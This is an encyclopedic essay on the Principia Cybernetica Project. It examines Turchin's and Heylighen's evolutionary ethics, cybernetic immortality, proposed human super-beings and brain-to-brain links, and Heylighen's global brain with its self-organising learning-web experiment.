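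Many planned nodes remained unwritten. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Expandable Table of Contents* (2007) marks 67 different topics as "empty", meaning they had a menu of links but no text. A few of these labels may have been out of date, since Turchin had written a short text on irritability, one of the 67. Thirty of the topics concern human society, including democracy, markets, the separation of powers and the human super-being. Others are central to the theory, such as information, goal, regulation and control hierarchy. "Human Freedom" was also empty, although the editors had relied on the idea of freedom to answer Goguen's political criticism.

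The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), in *The Principia Cybernetica Project*, admired the website but judged that it had "not really sparked a renaissance of cybernetic philosophy". He wrote that its ideas were basically those it had started with, although the editors had explained some of them more clearly and found more practical uses for them. Goertzel was a friendly critic, whom Principia Cybernetica Web's *PCP-news digest* describes as an old acquaintance.

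The project had more influence through the groups it helped start, including the *Journal of Memetics* and the Global Brain Group, and through its library. The editors put out-of-print books online, along with a dictionary of cybernetics by the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff. The American Society for Cybernetics offers a complete copy of Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* and credits the project for it.

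## Evolutionary ethics and cybernetic immortality

The editors of the Principia Cybernetica Project also wanted their philosophy to help people decide what to live for. They took much of their answer from the last chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, where Turchin tried to connect the history of evolution to a highest good, though he knew that scientists could not choose one for anyone.

### Why people need a supreme good

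Turchin traced the question of what people should want to two metasystem transitions. An animal seeks whatever satisfies it and cannot change what that is. In early human societies, culture began to shape what satisfied people, so that a hunter's pride in his endurance could outweigh his hunger. Once people began to question their society's norms, they noticed that reflection could change what they wanted, and they had to ask what they should want. Facts alone could not answer that question because, as Turchin put it, "a goal can only be deduced from a goal".

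Some people avoid the question by treating the love of knowledge, beauty and justice as part of human nature. Turchin replied that children who grew up among animals showed no understanding of such values. This is weak evidence, because many stories of wild children are unreliable and an inborn trait can still need the right conditions to develop. His better objection was that this view gives people no reason to improve on the values they already have.

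### The argument for a highest good

Turchin's argument has seven steps:

1. Science cannot choose a supreme goal, so the choice requires an act of will.
2. Evolution follows a "plan", a law by which matter becomes more highly organized. The law rules some things out but does not determine what will happen.
3. Ethical teachings that oppose this plan, or have nothing to do with it, eventually vanish without a trace.
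4. People know that they will die, and they want to be immortal.
5. No soul outlives the body, so people can last only through what they contribute to later stages of evolution.
6. Only constructive contributions last.
7. The highest good is therefore a constructive contribution to the evolution of the universe.

The act of will comes in the fourth step. After the third, Turchin asked why he should care about the plan of evolution, and he found no answer in the plan itself. Most people want to avoid death, but avoiding it becomes their supreme goal only if they choose to make it one. He called this choice the will to immortality.

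In this form, the argument avoids deriving what people ought to do from facts alone, a mistake that the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume identified. Turchin's premises include a goal, so he concludes only that people who want to last should contribute to evolution. *On the Naturalistic Fallacy* argues that the ban on deriving values from facts alone even clears the way for an evolutionary ethics, because studying how values originate may help people judge them.

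Turchin wanted more than conditional advice, which has no force for someone who does not share the goal. He wrote that a person without the will to immortality fails to fulfil a human function, like an animal that has lost the instinct to reproduce, although earlier in the same chapter he had insisted that nature gives human beings no goals. By 1991 he had moved closer to the mistake Hume identified, writing in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Creative immortality* that the plan of evolution itself "provides a basis for distinguishing between good and evil". The three editors were also inconsistent in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Will for immortality* (1993), where they called the will to immortality "evolutionarily demanded" and then said that nobody could justify it as the ultimate goal.

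Two of the factual steps are also doubtful. Destructive acts can last as long as constructive ones. Herostratus burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus in 356 BC so that people would remember him, and they still do. Turchin could reply that Herostratus left only a name, but the Spanish conquerors of Mexico destroyed the Aztec state and shaped the language and religion of more than a hundred million people alive today.

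The fifth step shifts from continued experience to a lasting contribution, but people who are afraid of dying usually fear the end of experience, which a contribution does not prevent. Turchin tried to address this by arguing that the core of a personality is its unrepeatable creative acts, not its stream of sensations. He thought of the soul as a form of organization, which might continue in stone, in letters or in the way one's descendants live. Some artists may find this consoling, but it redefines survival more than it offers a way to survive death.

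Turchin also had to explain how one person could matter among the three billion then alive. He answered that individual actions average out only when people act independently. In a connected society, small differences can grow, as in the rhyme in which a missing horseshoe nail leads to a lost shoe, a lame horse, a dead commander, crushed cavalry and a fleeing army. If each of these five steps has a one in ten chance of following from the last, one missing nail in 100,000 will lead to the army's defeat. Turchin concluded that people should treat every situation as a possible crisis and follow principles that make good results more likely. That is reasonable, but it weakens his promise of immortality, because people whose influence spreads so unpredictably cannot know whether their contributions were constructive.

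### Fitness as the basic value

The project's later ethics starts from natural selection. In his 2000 review of the project, Heylighen treated fitness, meaning survival and reproduction, as the essential value and continuing evolution as the basic purpose. Turchin did not reject this version. He and Heylighen both signed Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ethics*, which contains much of the same text. But Turchin's argument depends on a mortal person's wish to last, whereas fitness can apply to anything that survives, including genes and memes. Memes, a term the biologist Richard Dawkins introduced in 1976, are ideas, habits and other pieces of culture that people copy from one another.

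Heylighen also denied that anyone could derive values from facts about nature. He wrote that people are free to choose any goal, even suicide, but that those whose goals are incompatible with survival will disappear and be forgotten. He concluded that people who want to avoid this must do everything they can to maximize survival. This conclusion is too strong even for someone who wants to survive. A firefighter, for example, wants to live but accepts some danger to save other people.

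Heylighen drew practical advice from the biology of reproduction. Mice and insects breed quickly and die young, which works well where early death is likely and resources are plentiful. Elephants and tortoises live longer and have fewer offspring, which works better where life is safer but resources are limited. He thought that modern society increasingly resembled the second environment, and that people should therefore value long life and personal development over having many children.

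Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Values* treats happiness as a strong sign of fitness, because natural selection has made people enjoy things that helped their ancestors survive. It makes an exception for happiness that cannot last. If opioid drugs could make everyone perfectly happy today, but society could not keep this up, long-term survival would take priority.

The connection between happiness and fitness looks weak in rich countries. Finland regularly comes first in international surveys of happiness, but its women have about 1.3 children each, well below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep the population steady without immigration. The editors could reply that Finnish ideas may spread even if Finnish families shrink, since they defined fitness as the chance that "our genes (or memes)" will still exist in future generations. But fitness measured by genes can conflict with fitness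 measured by memes. Isaac Newton, for example, had no children but enormous cultural influence.

Heylighen went beyond conditional advice when he suggested that "we might equate" good with anything that contributes to survival and the continuation of evolution. The English philosopher G. E. Moore introduced the term "naturalistic fallacy" in 1903 for definitions of this sort. If "good" meant "helpful for survival", it would make no sense to ask, as people often do, whether something that helps a dictatorship survive is good.

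Heylighen was more cautious in *Ethics and Complexity*, a later paper with the philosopher Clément Vidal. They warned that past adaptations may not suit present conditions and compared them to past returns on the stock market. They also offered a new reply to Hume, arguing that scientists make progress by relying on observed patterns they cannot prove will continue, so people can base ethics on nature without a strict proof. They added that Hume's objection matters only to those who believe moral rules reflect a reality independent of the observer.

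Neither reply works. Scientists can check a prediction against what happens, but there is no similar test of whether survival is the right goal. Vidal and Heylighen raise this problem themselves when they ask, in discussing pragmatic ethics, what it means for a moral rule to work best. Hume's point is also about logical inference, so it applies to rules people invent as well as those they discover. Hume himself thought morality depended on human feelings.

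*Evolution to Autonomy* reports another common objection, that evolutionary considerations are too general to guide anyone. The editors partly avoided it with a more concrete list of values, including health, wealth, safety, freedom and equality. They derived the list from the features of societies that go with higher average happiness, and found that it closely matched the values behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This is a sensible method, but it doesn't rely on evolutionary theory, so someone who cared only about happiness could use it just as well.

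### Cruel and mindless successors

The editors valued survival, but also the growth of intelligence, organization and mastery over the universe, so they did not think that everything that survives is good. They argued that survival requires this growth because those who stop innovating eventually lose to those who continue. But some bacteria have kept much the same form for more than a billion years. Survival and progress are therefore separate values, and choosing between them would require a further standard.

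An empire that exterminated its rivals, kept most of its own people in misery and supported excellent science for ten thousand years would do well on survival, intelligence and mastery. Heylighen defined evil as anything that destroys, kills or thwarts the development of fit systems. But if fitness means survival, the exterminated peoples were not fit, and the definition does not condemn killing them. He certainly did not intend this, since he wanted moral rules that restrain selfishness and encourage cooperation. But his reason was that cooperation helps societies survive, and this empire would survive without it.

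Turchin's standard of constructive contribution at least excludes organisms that merely persist, but it does not rule out cruelty. In the same chapter, he mentioned the thousands of slaves who had to build a pyramid and looked forward to machines that would do such work. Historians now think that most of the builders were paid or conscripted Egyptians. But even if they had been slaves, as Turchin assumed, their suffering would not have made the pyramid less lasting or less organized. His defence of creative freedom would protect some slaves, but mainly for the sake of what they might create.

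Self-copying machines that spread between the stars without ever improving would survive but would not continue evolution in the editors' sense. A successor that invented and explored brilliantly but felt nothing is a harder case, because it could qualify. Heylighen thought that people are conscious because they are aware of their own experiences and can control them, and that no deeper problem of consciousness remains. On that view, anything that intelligent would probably be conscious. Turchin was less confident and called consciousness and the will a riddle. If he was right, a universe in which nobody was left to enjoy anything could be good by his ethics. This matters more if the successors are likely to be machines.

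The difficulty remains even if every successor is conscious. Suppose ten billion people could live happily for 10,000 years or miserably for 11,000, with equal progress in both cases. A person whose basic value is survival should prefer the longer, miserable future. To avoid that conclusion, the editors would have to value well-being for its own sake, and fitness would no longer be the only source of their ethics.

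### Three kinds of immortality

In "The Cybernetic Manifesto" of 1989, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Turchin and Joslyn distinguished three ways in which people have hoped to survive death:

- **Metaphysical immortality** is the survival of the soul in traditional religions. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metaphysical immortality* also includes reincarnation.
- **Creative immortality** is survival through a lasting contribution to culture and evolution, the only kind that the argument in Turchin's 1977 book supports.
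- **Cybernetic immortality** is the survival of a person's organization after a change in the material that carries it.

"The Cybernetic Manifesto" presents cybernetic immortality as a way to provide the supreme goal that declining religions no longer could. It admits that its ideas about cybernetic immortality are vague and that people alive in 1989 could realistically hope only for creative immortality.

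Turchin conceded in 1991 that creative immortality might seem "rather pale", but he thought it real enough for imaginative people. Few people now read Newton, but later science depends on his work. Turchin also retold the story of Archimedes, who supposedly told a Roman soldier to kill him but spare his drawings.

In *Biological immortality*, Turchin (1991) added the endless continuation of the present human body as a possibility and gave three reasons to doubt it. Ageing may be too deeply built into the body to switch off. An endless life without development would be a nightmare of repetition. Accidents would also still kill people who did not age. With a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal accident each year, they would live about 2,000 years on average, and fewer than 1 in 100 would reach 10,000.

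### From the book to the manifesto

Turchin had been much less hopeful for individuals in 1977. At the end of the book, he asked whether some future consciousness might resurrect the people of the present. He answered that everything then known suggested it would not, and that evolution could proceed without it. "Like the apes from which they originated, people are not worth resurrection," he wrote, and only their creations would remain. He left a little room for hope because nobody understood consciousness. He also thought that people whose nervous systems merged might form a new consciousness that was immortal in principle.

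Twelve years later, he and Joslyn called the loss of a human brain "an evolutionary absurdity". This does not strictly contradict the book, which was about bringing back the dead, while the manifesto was about keeping future people from dying. But Turchin had clearly changed his mind about what evolution needs, since he no longer thought that individuals could die without loss once they had made their contribution.

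The manifesto compares biological and cultural evolution. Natural selection tests genetic changes by building bodies, so it has to remove old bodies to make room for new ones. In culture, changes come from the human brain, so destroying it gains nothing. Joslyn and Turchin later added on Principia Cybernetica Web that memes, unlike bodies, must be immortal.

They overlooked that new ideas also need room to develop. Cybernetics became respectable in the Soviet Union only after Stalin died, and an immortal Stalin might have suppressed it forever. Similar effects occur without a dictator. In 2019 the economist Pierre Azoulay and his colleagues reported that when eminent life scientists died early, researchers who had not worked with them published more in the dead scientists' fields, and other scientists cited much of this new work heavily. Immortal people would need some way to give up power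 and influence, which people now lose when they die.

The editors also pointed out that most of what a person learns disappears at death. This is a good reason to record knowledge, but it doesn't show that the person must survive. If a dying engineer could pass on everything she knew to her students, evolution would lose very little when she died.

### Gradual replacement

The case for cybernetic immortality has two main premises. The first is that a person is ultimately a certain organization of matter, with consciousness at the highest level of its control hierarchy. The second is that this organization can survive a partial, and perhaps complete, replacement of its material.

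Ordinary life supports the second premise up to a point. Most nerve cells in the human cortex last a lifetime, but they constantly replace their proteins, and nobody thinks this kills the person. Suppose surgeons replace one nerve cell with an electronic device that responds to every signal as the cell did. The patient notices nothing, so they replace another, and eventually all of the roughly 86 billion in the brain. It would be hard to name a step at which the patient died.

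This shows that her behaviour would continue, but not that her experience would. If consciousness depends on the chemistry of living cells, it might fade while the devices went on producing the same speech, including the claim that she felt fine. The philosopher David Chalmers considers this implausible, because she would be completely wrong about her own experience while still thinking clearly. His reply is strong but not a proof, and the first premise assumes that organization is enough.

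The editors proposed a different route in *Cybernetic Immortality*, on Principia Cybernetica Web. A computer would work so closely with its user that it learned to anticipate her every reaction and desire. The two would in a sense merge, and when her body died, the computer might carry on "as if nothing had happened".

This is much less convincing than replacing cells, because the computer would learn to predict her from the outside. A husband of fifty years may be able to finish his wife's sentences, but she does not survive in him when she dies. Turchin's own theory of models explains how a system can predict someone's behaviour perfectly without having the organization that produced it. In his siege example, the candle in the leader's tent burned at the same rate as the one under the wall but could not light the gunpowder.

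The editors also expected beings made of living tissue and electronic networks, perhaps with directly connected nervous systems. They wrote on Principia Cybernetica Web that such a being could outlive any of its biological parts. This would not necessarily keep the people in it alive, just as a company can outlive all its founders. The editors left open whether the being would be one individual or a society.

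### Copying

If organization is all that matters, someone could also survive as a copy. Suppose a machine records a woman's complete organization and builds two exact copies while she sleeps. Both wake up with her memories and believe they are her. They cannot both be her, because they are two people and will soon have different experiences. If she wakes up as well, the copies would hardly make her willing to die.

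The English philosopher Derek Parfit argued that such cases show that identity is not what matters. In his view, a person should care whether someone will exist with the right psychological connections to her, and a copy can have these. Supporters of cybernetic immortality could adopt this view, but Turchin's ethics began from a protest against the disintegration of one's own personality, and the wish to avoid that is harder to satisfy with a copy.

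The manifesto anticipates something like copying when it says that immortal persons might reproduce themselves "in different materials". It compares them to genes, which last by being copied and also change over time. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Immortality through Replication*, an unfinished page, similarly describes exact copying as a form of stability. But a person, unlike a gene, has a stake in which copy survives. The manifesto also predicts that future persons may differ from us as much as we differ from viruses, while keeping the same "defining principle". Without an account of that principle, it is unclear why this would be anyone's survival rather than a long line of descendants.

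Copying is hard to avoid because it solves the problem of accidents. If three copies each face the same annual risk of 1 in 2,000, and are kept far enough apart for their risks to be independent, the chance of losing all three in one year is 1 in 8 billion. Survivors could replace any lost copy each year. The original person benefits from these odds only if she lives on in whichever copy remains.

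### Moritz's personas

Elan Moritz took up the idea in *Metasystems, Memes and Cybernetic Immortality*, in the project's 1995 *World Futures* issue. The project's editors say in their introduction that he combined metasystem transition theory with memetics, the study of how memes spread, to discuss how cybernetically immortal beings might evolve. He built on Heylighen's 1991 version of cybernetic immortality, which depended on immortal systems of memes.

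About thirty years later, Moritz described his proposal as a prediction of "Postorganic Immortal Personas". His example was a model built from George Washington's collected writings that would predict what Washington would say. Moritz concentrated on memes carried by language. He now regards the persona as an exact description of modern AI agents based on language models. He also thinks these systems have achieved the mechanics of cybernetic immortality, with the drawback that algorithms decide which ideas spread.

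The first comparison is fair in terms of method. *Chatting with the dead* (Henrickson, 2023) discusses a man who used OpenAI's language models to build a chatbot from his dead fiancée's messages. The chatbot appeared to imitate her writing style accurately, and he had emotional conversations with it. However, a language model learns most of its abilities from other people's writing before it is given one person's messages, so much of a Washington persona would not come from Washington.

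Moritz's second claim is too strong. *Digital Immortality* distinguishes direct uploading, which would copy a mind by scanning the brain, from indirect uploading, in which a future AI would reconstruct a personality from the traces it left. Moritz's personas are indirect uploads, and many different minds could have left the same traces. For example, Washington's letters cannot reveal a childhood memory that he never wrote down or mentioned.

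In *Survival as a Digital Ghost*, Steinhart (2007) accepts a looser sense of survival. He argues that people already survive to some extent in diaries, photographs and films, and that a program could preserve much more by reproducing a person's patterns of belief and desire. On this view, creative and cybernetic immortality differ partly in degree. But the manifesto promised the survival of the organization that made someone conscious, and a program could reproduce Washington's opinions without having any experience of its own.

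## The predicted merging of people into super-beings

Turchin and Joslyn expected people to become immortal by joining together. In "The Cybernetic Manifesto", on Principia Cybernetica Web, they predicted that human integration would continue in two directions, which they called width and depth. Width meant bringing more people under common institutions, and depth meant connecting people more closely, eventually through direct links between their nervous systems.

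### Width and depth

Turchin and Joslyn expected people to merge in width, with existing cultures growing into a world society whose government would also manage the whole biosphere. Governments have already done a little of this management. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer while scientists measured whether it was recovering, which is control even in Joslyn's strong sense. Governments have also agreed on targets for the climate and wildlife, but have often missed them.

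The manifesto also foresees integration in depth, meaning the "physical integration" of individuals into "human super-beings". It does not explain how super-beings, which include only those who join them, would fit into a world society that includes everyone. If super-beings end up in control, it is unclear what a world government would still decide, or whether ordinary people would have any part in governing.

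Heylighen, the project's third editor, agreed in his comments of January 1990 that the next transition would turn people into "human super-beings", and he thought it had already begun, but he differed in describing it as a new mental ability. People can control how they combine concepts but not how they form them, and at the next level they would form new concepts deliberately. For example, anyone can combine a horse and a horn to imagine a unicorn, but nobody knows a reliable way to invent a concept as useful as energy, which physicists took well over a century to work out. Such an ability would fit Turchin's functional formula without requiring anyone to connect two brains.

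### How joined people might experience it

In the last pages of his 1977 book, Turchin wrote that people would undoubtedly learn to exchange information directly between nervous systems, perhaps fairly soon. He added that "obviously" a higher system of control over the joined network would have to accompany this. This is not so obvious, because two people on the telephone exchange information without a controller, and a faster connection would not create one. Turchin's claim is more plausible if the joined people have to act as one, because something must then settle their disagreements. By his definition, the link would be a metasystem transition only in that case.

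Turchin thought people might experience the new controller in two ways. Each person's consciousness might stay as it is now, and the controller might be something alien above it that nobody could reach directly. Or physical integration might produce a higher consciousness, "merging the souls of individual people into a single Supreme Soul". He called the second prospect "both more probable and more attractive". He gave no reason for thinking it more probable, but said it attracted him because he found it hard to accept that humanity would always consist of short-lived individuals who die before their plans are realized.

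If cutting the link between the two halves of a brain can divide awareness, then building a link of similar size between two people's brains might unite it. Roughly 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his colleagues tested people whose surgeons had cut these fibres to treat epilepsy. A patient could say that he had seen nothing while the hand controlled by the other half of his brain picked out the object in a picture. Researchers still disagree about whether such patients have two minds.

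The closest natural case suggests otherwise. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are joined at the skull, and a bridge of tissue connects their brains. According to their family, each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. Yet they have different personalities and sometimes quarrel, and neither seems to feel that an alien controller is directing her.

Joined people might also lose track of whose thoughts were whose. In 2008 the philosopher William Hirstein proposed connecting the areas that represent the world in one person's brain to the decision-making areas in another's. He expected the receiver to recognize the incoming experience as someone else's. *Mine or Yours?* (2026) compares this expectation with the behaviour of language models. When a model received its partner's reflections as a signed text message, it never reported the partner's assigned priority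 as its own. When the researchers linked the models' internal memories and gave both equal weight, it made this mistake in about half its answers. This is weak evidence about brains, but it shows why researchers could not rely on a joined person to say which thoughts were hers.

Turchin's preference for a single consciousness is also hard to reconcile with the manifesto, where he and Joslyn insist that a super-being must preserve its members' creative free will as an "inviolable foundation". If the members have merged into one mind, it is hard to say whose free will remains, and the possibility Turchin finds less attractive would protect their free will better.

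### "Human plankton"

The 1977 book used "super-being" to mean humanity as a whole, but the manifesto's super-beings would include only a small part of humanity and leave the rest as "human plankton". Since joining had to be voluntary, Turchin and Joslyn thought many people would not want immortality enough to make the necessary sacrifices, starting with "a vehement drive to develop science".

The Cybernetic Manifesto bases its forecast partly on the history of life, which it compares to a pyramid whose base widens as its top rises. It states that human bodies make up little of the world's living matter, most of which still consists of single-celled and primitive many-celled organisms such as plankton. In 2018 the biologists Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that people account for about 0.01 per cent of living matter by carbon and plants, mostly on land, for about 80 per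 cent. The manifesto was therefore right about the human share but wrong about the base of the pyramid. In any case, the comparison shows only that simpler forms of life can persist beside complex ones. It cannot predict what share of a species will join something larger, and Principia Cybernetica Web's own page on cybernetic immortality describes a larger unity of "possibly, all of the humanity".

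The manifesto's main argument that the integrated part would control the universe concerns space travel:

1. Humanity can have a cosmic role only if someone travels to distant stars.
2. Such a journey would take ten, twenty or fifty human generations.
3. Those who make a decision must be rewarded for it, or they will never make it.
4. Mortal travellers would die before they arrived, so only integrated, immortal creatures will go.

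The second premise is, if anything, optimistic, because a ship would have to travel at about 1,000 kilometres a second, some 60 times as fast as the Voyager 1 probe, to reach even the nearest star, about 4.2 light years away, in fifty generations of 25 years.

The third premise contradicts Turchin's own ethics. He held that people make their greatest efforts for the sake of contributions that outlast them, so he should have expected some to set out on a journey that only their descendants would finish. And if the argument works, it supports long life rather than merging, because an immortal person who had never merged with anyone could also make the trip.

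Distance also limits the size of a super-being. A signal can reach the far side of the Earth through optical fibre in about a tenth of a second, less time than a person needs to react to a flash of light. A signal to the nearest star takes more than four years. A planet might therefore hold one closely connected mind, but beings around different stars would have to think separately and could become rivals.

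### The 1993 wording

In August 1993 all three editors signed a revised account, Principia Cybernetica Web's *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*. It repeats several paragraphs of the manifesto almost word for word.

| Subject | 1989 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Nervous systems joined to each other | Nervous systems joined to machines and to each other |
| People who stay out | Unable to compete with the integrated part | Sentence removed |
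| Their future | "Human plankton" | Sentence removed, but the phrase remains in the passage on space travel |
| Sacrifices | Certainly necessary | Sentence removed |
| The cosmos | "The battlefield" | "The arena for evolution" |
| Control of the universe | The integrated part | The integrated part |
| Survival | No general statement about super-beings | Super-beings will have "advantages for survival" |

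The revision is gentler in tone, but its prediction is nearly the same. The integrated part still controls the universe, and the new phrase about survival brings back much of the competition that the editors had removed. The editors did not explain the changes. Goguen's attack on the manifesto may have influenced the changes, since the editors acknowledged on Principia Cybernetica Web that they had learned from it to express their ideas more carefully. They left the 1989 text on the same website.

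The editors marked the 1993 page "to be completed". According to the list of contents on Principia Cybernetica Web, they had still not written the planned entry on the "Cosmic role of humankind" by 2007.

### Whether joining would stay voluntary

Nothing in the manifesto suggests that anyone would be forced to join. But people can join without being forced and still end up with a result that almost none of them wanted. Suppose ten people are considering a merger and only one wants it. The second would rather that nobody merged, but will join once somebody has, so as not to fall behind. The third will join once two have, and so on up to the tenth. Once the first person joins, the other nine follow, though all nine would have preferred to stay as they were. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed such chains in 1978.

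The project came to rely on such pressure. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* describes integration through the internet, which does not require joined brains. It predicts that participants will gain a competitive advantage and that others "will have to imitate them if they don't want to be left behind".

The manifesto predicts both that few people will join and that those who don't will lose control of everything. These predictions are hard to reconcile, because if the loss is that serious, many reluctant people will join to avoid it, and the merged group will not stay small. It might stay small if joining were very expensive, or if the first members refused to admit others. But then many of the people outside would not have chosen to be there, and the manifesto considers only those who do not wish to join.

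A defender could answer that losing influence is not the same as being coerced. The FAQ compares people who stay outside to those who refuse to use a car or a telephone, and nobody forces such people to buy one. But someone without a telephone can still vote, own a house and take a company to court. The manifesto promises outsiders no such rights. The FAQ offers them toleration on condition that they do not harm or endanger those inside, but it does not say who would judge what counts as harm. If the insiders did, they could class an outsider who refused to give up her land as a danger. The word "plankton" is unfortunately apt, because people warm the sea without considering the plankton in it, even though they do not force plankton to join anything.

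The 1977 book contains a better reason to protect outsiders. Turchin advised people to preserve as many variations as possible, and not to cut off any possibility irreversibly, in case evolution had taken a wrong turn. Super-beings who followed this advice would keep some ordinary people alive. But he thought it would be enough to preserve the variations in a "miniature, compressed form", and a small reserve would do that.

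Turchin also asked in 1977 whether future people would want physical integration at all, and "what will they want to want?" People could already manipulate one another's desires, and he expected them to get better at this as they learned how the brain works. Goertzel raised a similar worry about the global brain in an interview with Heylighen on the website of IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology. Heylighen had said that people would get as much or as little freedom as they wanted. Goertzel replied that the system might shape nearly everyone not to want freedom.

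Whether members could leave also matters, but the manifesto does not discuss it. If joined people confused one another's thoughts as the language models did, a member who said she wanted to stay might be reporting someone else's wish. One safeguard would be to disconnect her regularly and ask again, but this would work only if she could still live separately and somebody had the power to make the super-being let her go.

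### Brain links in 2025 and 2026

According to *Mine or Yours?*, existing links between human brains have passed only simple, mostly binary signals. In the usual method, described in *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, electrodes on the sender's scalp record brain waves, a computer decodes an intention from them, and a magnetic coil stimulates the receiver's brain, often making her see a flash of light. In 2014 Carles Grau and his colleagues used this method to send short greetings over the internet at about two bits a minute. At five bits per letter, a four-letter word takes ten minutes. The linguist Christophe Coupé and his colleagues estimate that ordinary speech carries about 39 bits a second, which is more than a thousand times as fast.

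BrainNet, which *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) still uses as its main example, connected three people in a game like Tetris. Two senders could see the screen, and each sent a yes or no on whether to rotate a falling block. The receiver could not see the screen and had to act on their signals. In the original experiment, five groups were right about 81 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

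Researchers can use implants more freely in animals than in people. *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces* describes a one-way system in which one person's brain waves steer two mice. The person has eight commands, such as "both left" or "first mouse right", so each carries three bits.

Links from a brain to a computer are much further along. Heylighen's *Direct Interfaces into the Global Brain* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 1997) mentions experiments from 1991 in which people moved a cursor with their brain waves. Implants now let people with paralysis do far more. *Towards Predictive Communication* reports that one system turns imagined handwriting into text at up to 90 characters a minute, or about 18 words a minute, compared with roughly 150 in conversation.

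Elon Musk's company Neuralink has the best-known implant. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that in November 2026 American regulators approved the country's first pivotal trial of an implanted brain-computer interface, the kind of trial a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Neuralink had by then worked with more than 30 participants. Vance's *The Merge* describes the first participant, Noland Arbaugh, who moves a cursor by thought, and reports that Musk expects humans and machines to become one. Musk's expectation is closer to the editors' 1993 version than to the 1989 manifesto.

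These implants mostly read from the brain, whereas a super-being would also have to write to it. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active human trials for controlling devices and for decoding words from thought. The trial to restore sight, which would send information into the brain, is still "upcoming", though the company has put a visual implant in a blind cat. Connecting two people with implants remains an idea, which *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* raises as a possible form of team therapy after a stroke.

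Even a perfect two-way version of Arbaugh's implant would be a tiny connection compared with the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. His implant has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 200,000 of those fibres.

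## The global brain after Turchin

Heylighen kept Turchin's prediction of a further metasystem transition, but in his version people connect through computers instead of joining their nervous systems. People and machines together form a "global brain", a name the British writer Peter Russell introduced in a 1982 book.

Speed alone is a good reason to connect people through computers. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), Heylighen estimated that a 10,000-byte letter carried for a month by mounted couriers travelled at about 0.03 bits a second. That is about as fast as Grau's brain-to-brain greetings. When Heylighen wrote, the best optical cables already carried billions of bits a second.

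In 1996 Heylighen and Goertzel started the Global Brain Group, a discussion forum that held its first conference in Brussels in 2001. PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* describes the Global Brain Institute, which opened in Brussels in 2012 with Heylighen as its director.

### What the hypothesis claims

Heylighen defined the global brain as the "distributed intelligence" that emerges from all the people and machines interacting over the internet, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Francis Heylighen*. Intelligence is distributed when the ability to solve a problem is spread across people or computers rather than held by any one of them. The global brain acts as the nervous system of a "superorganism", an organism whose parts are organisms. It stores what people know, coordinates what they do, and combines their partial solutions to problems.

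In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen went further and wrote that the network would sense, interpret, learn, think, decide and initiate actions. His predictions for the coming decades included an automated distribution network, a computer immune system and a global consensus about values. Automated warehouses and security software partly fulfil the first two, but governments still disagree deeply about values, including how far a state should control the internet.

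The same paper describes society as a superorganism, though a loose one like a sponge or slime mould, whose cells can also survive alone. But it then makes a weaker claim, that what matters is how useful it is to model society *as if* it were an organism. A model can be useful without being literally true, so this claim would hold even if the network never decided anything. Heylighen also writes on his university page, however, that humanity is undergoing a metasystem transition, which is a claim about what is happening in the world.

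### Links that strengthen with use

Bollen and Heylighen tried to make the web learn as a brain does. Connections between nerve cells that are active together tend to grow stronger, as the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949. Links on the web stay as their authors wrote them, however many people use them. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, gave each link a strength, S, and three rules for changing it:

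- Frequency: if a user goes from A to B, S(A, B) rises by 1.
- Transitivity: if a user goes from A to B and then to C, S(A, C) rises by 0.5.
- Symmetry: if a user goes from A to B, S(B, A) rises by 0.3.

Suppose a health website has pages on flu (A), vaccines (B) and clinic hours (C). The flu page displays only its strongest links, the weakest of which has a strength of 4.8. At first, none of these links leads to clinic hours. Ten visitors then go from A to B to C, which raises S(A, C) to 5, so the flu page now displays a link to C. The next ten visitors use it to go straight from A to C.

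| Link | After 10 visits by A → B → C | After 10 more by A → C |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | 10 | 10 |
| B → C | 10 | 10 |
| A → C | 5 | 15 |
| B → A | 3 | 3 |
| C → B | 3 | 3 |
| C → A | 0 | 3 |

The shortcut is now the strongest of these links on the flu page. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning Webs* explains that users could reduce a long path to a single link by repeating this process. Some shortcuts will be useless. A user who goes from "cat" to "mouse" to "cheese" strengthens a link from "cat" to "cheese", but if later users ignore it, more popular links will push it down the list.

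Bollen and Heylighen tested the rules on a network of 150 common English nouns. Each noun had a page with links to the other 149, listed ten at a time in order of strength. The initial strengths were random and very small. Volunteers from newsgroups and mailing lists started at a random noun and repeatedly chose the word they associated most strongly with the current one. The experiment ran twice, in 1995 according to Principia Cybernetica Web. Each run had over 600 participants, who made about ten choices each, and only the second run used the symmetry rule.

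At the start, the page for "mind" listed "table", "order" and "figure" first. After users had made 4,200 choices across the network, the page's top three links were "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". At least six of the 20 strongest links in the second run had gained strength from transitivity or symmetry before users began choosing them directly. This helped because only about one user in four asked for a second list of ten words, so users might never have seen good associations further down.

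In the first run, users also quickly ended up among a group of closely linked words, and the pages outside it got too few visits to improve. Symmetry reduced this effect by creating links that led out of the group.

A cluster analysis of the second network found nine groups of related words, such as "day", "week" and "year". Most of the groups make sense, though they include only 83 of the 150 nouns. The analysis put "boy" and "man" with "life" and "health", but "girl", "woman" and "wife" with "love", "house" and "bed", in a group that also included "father". The network seems to reflect its users' stereotypes as well as their knowledge.

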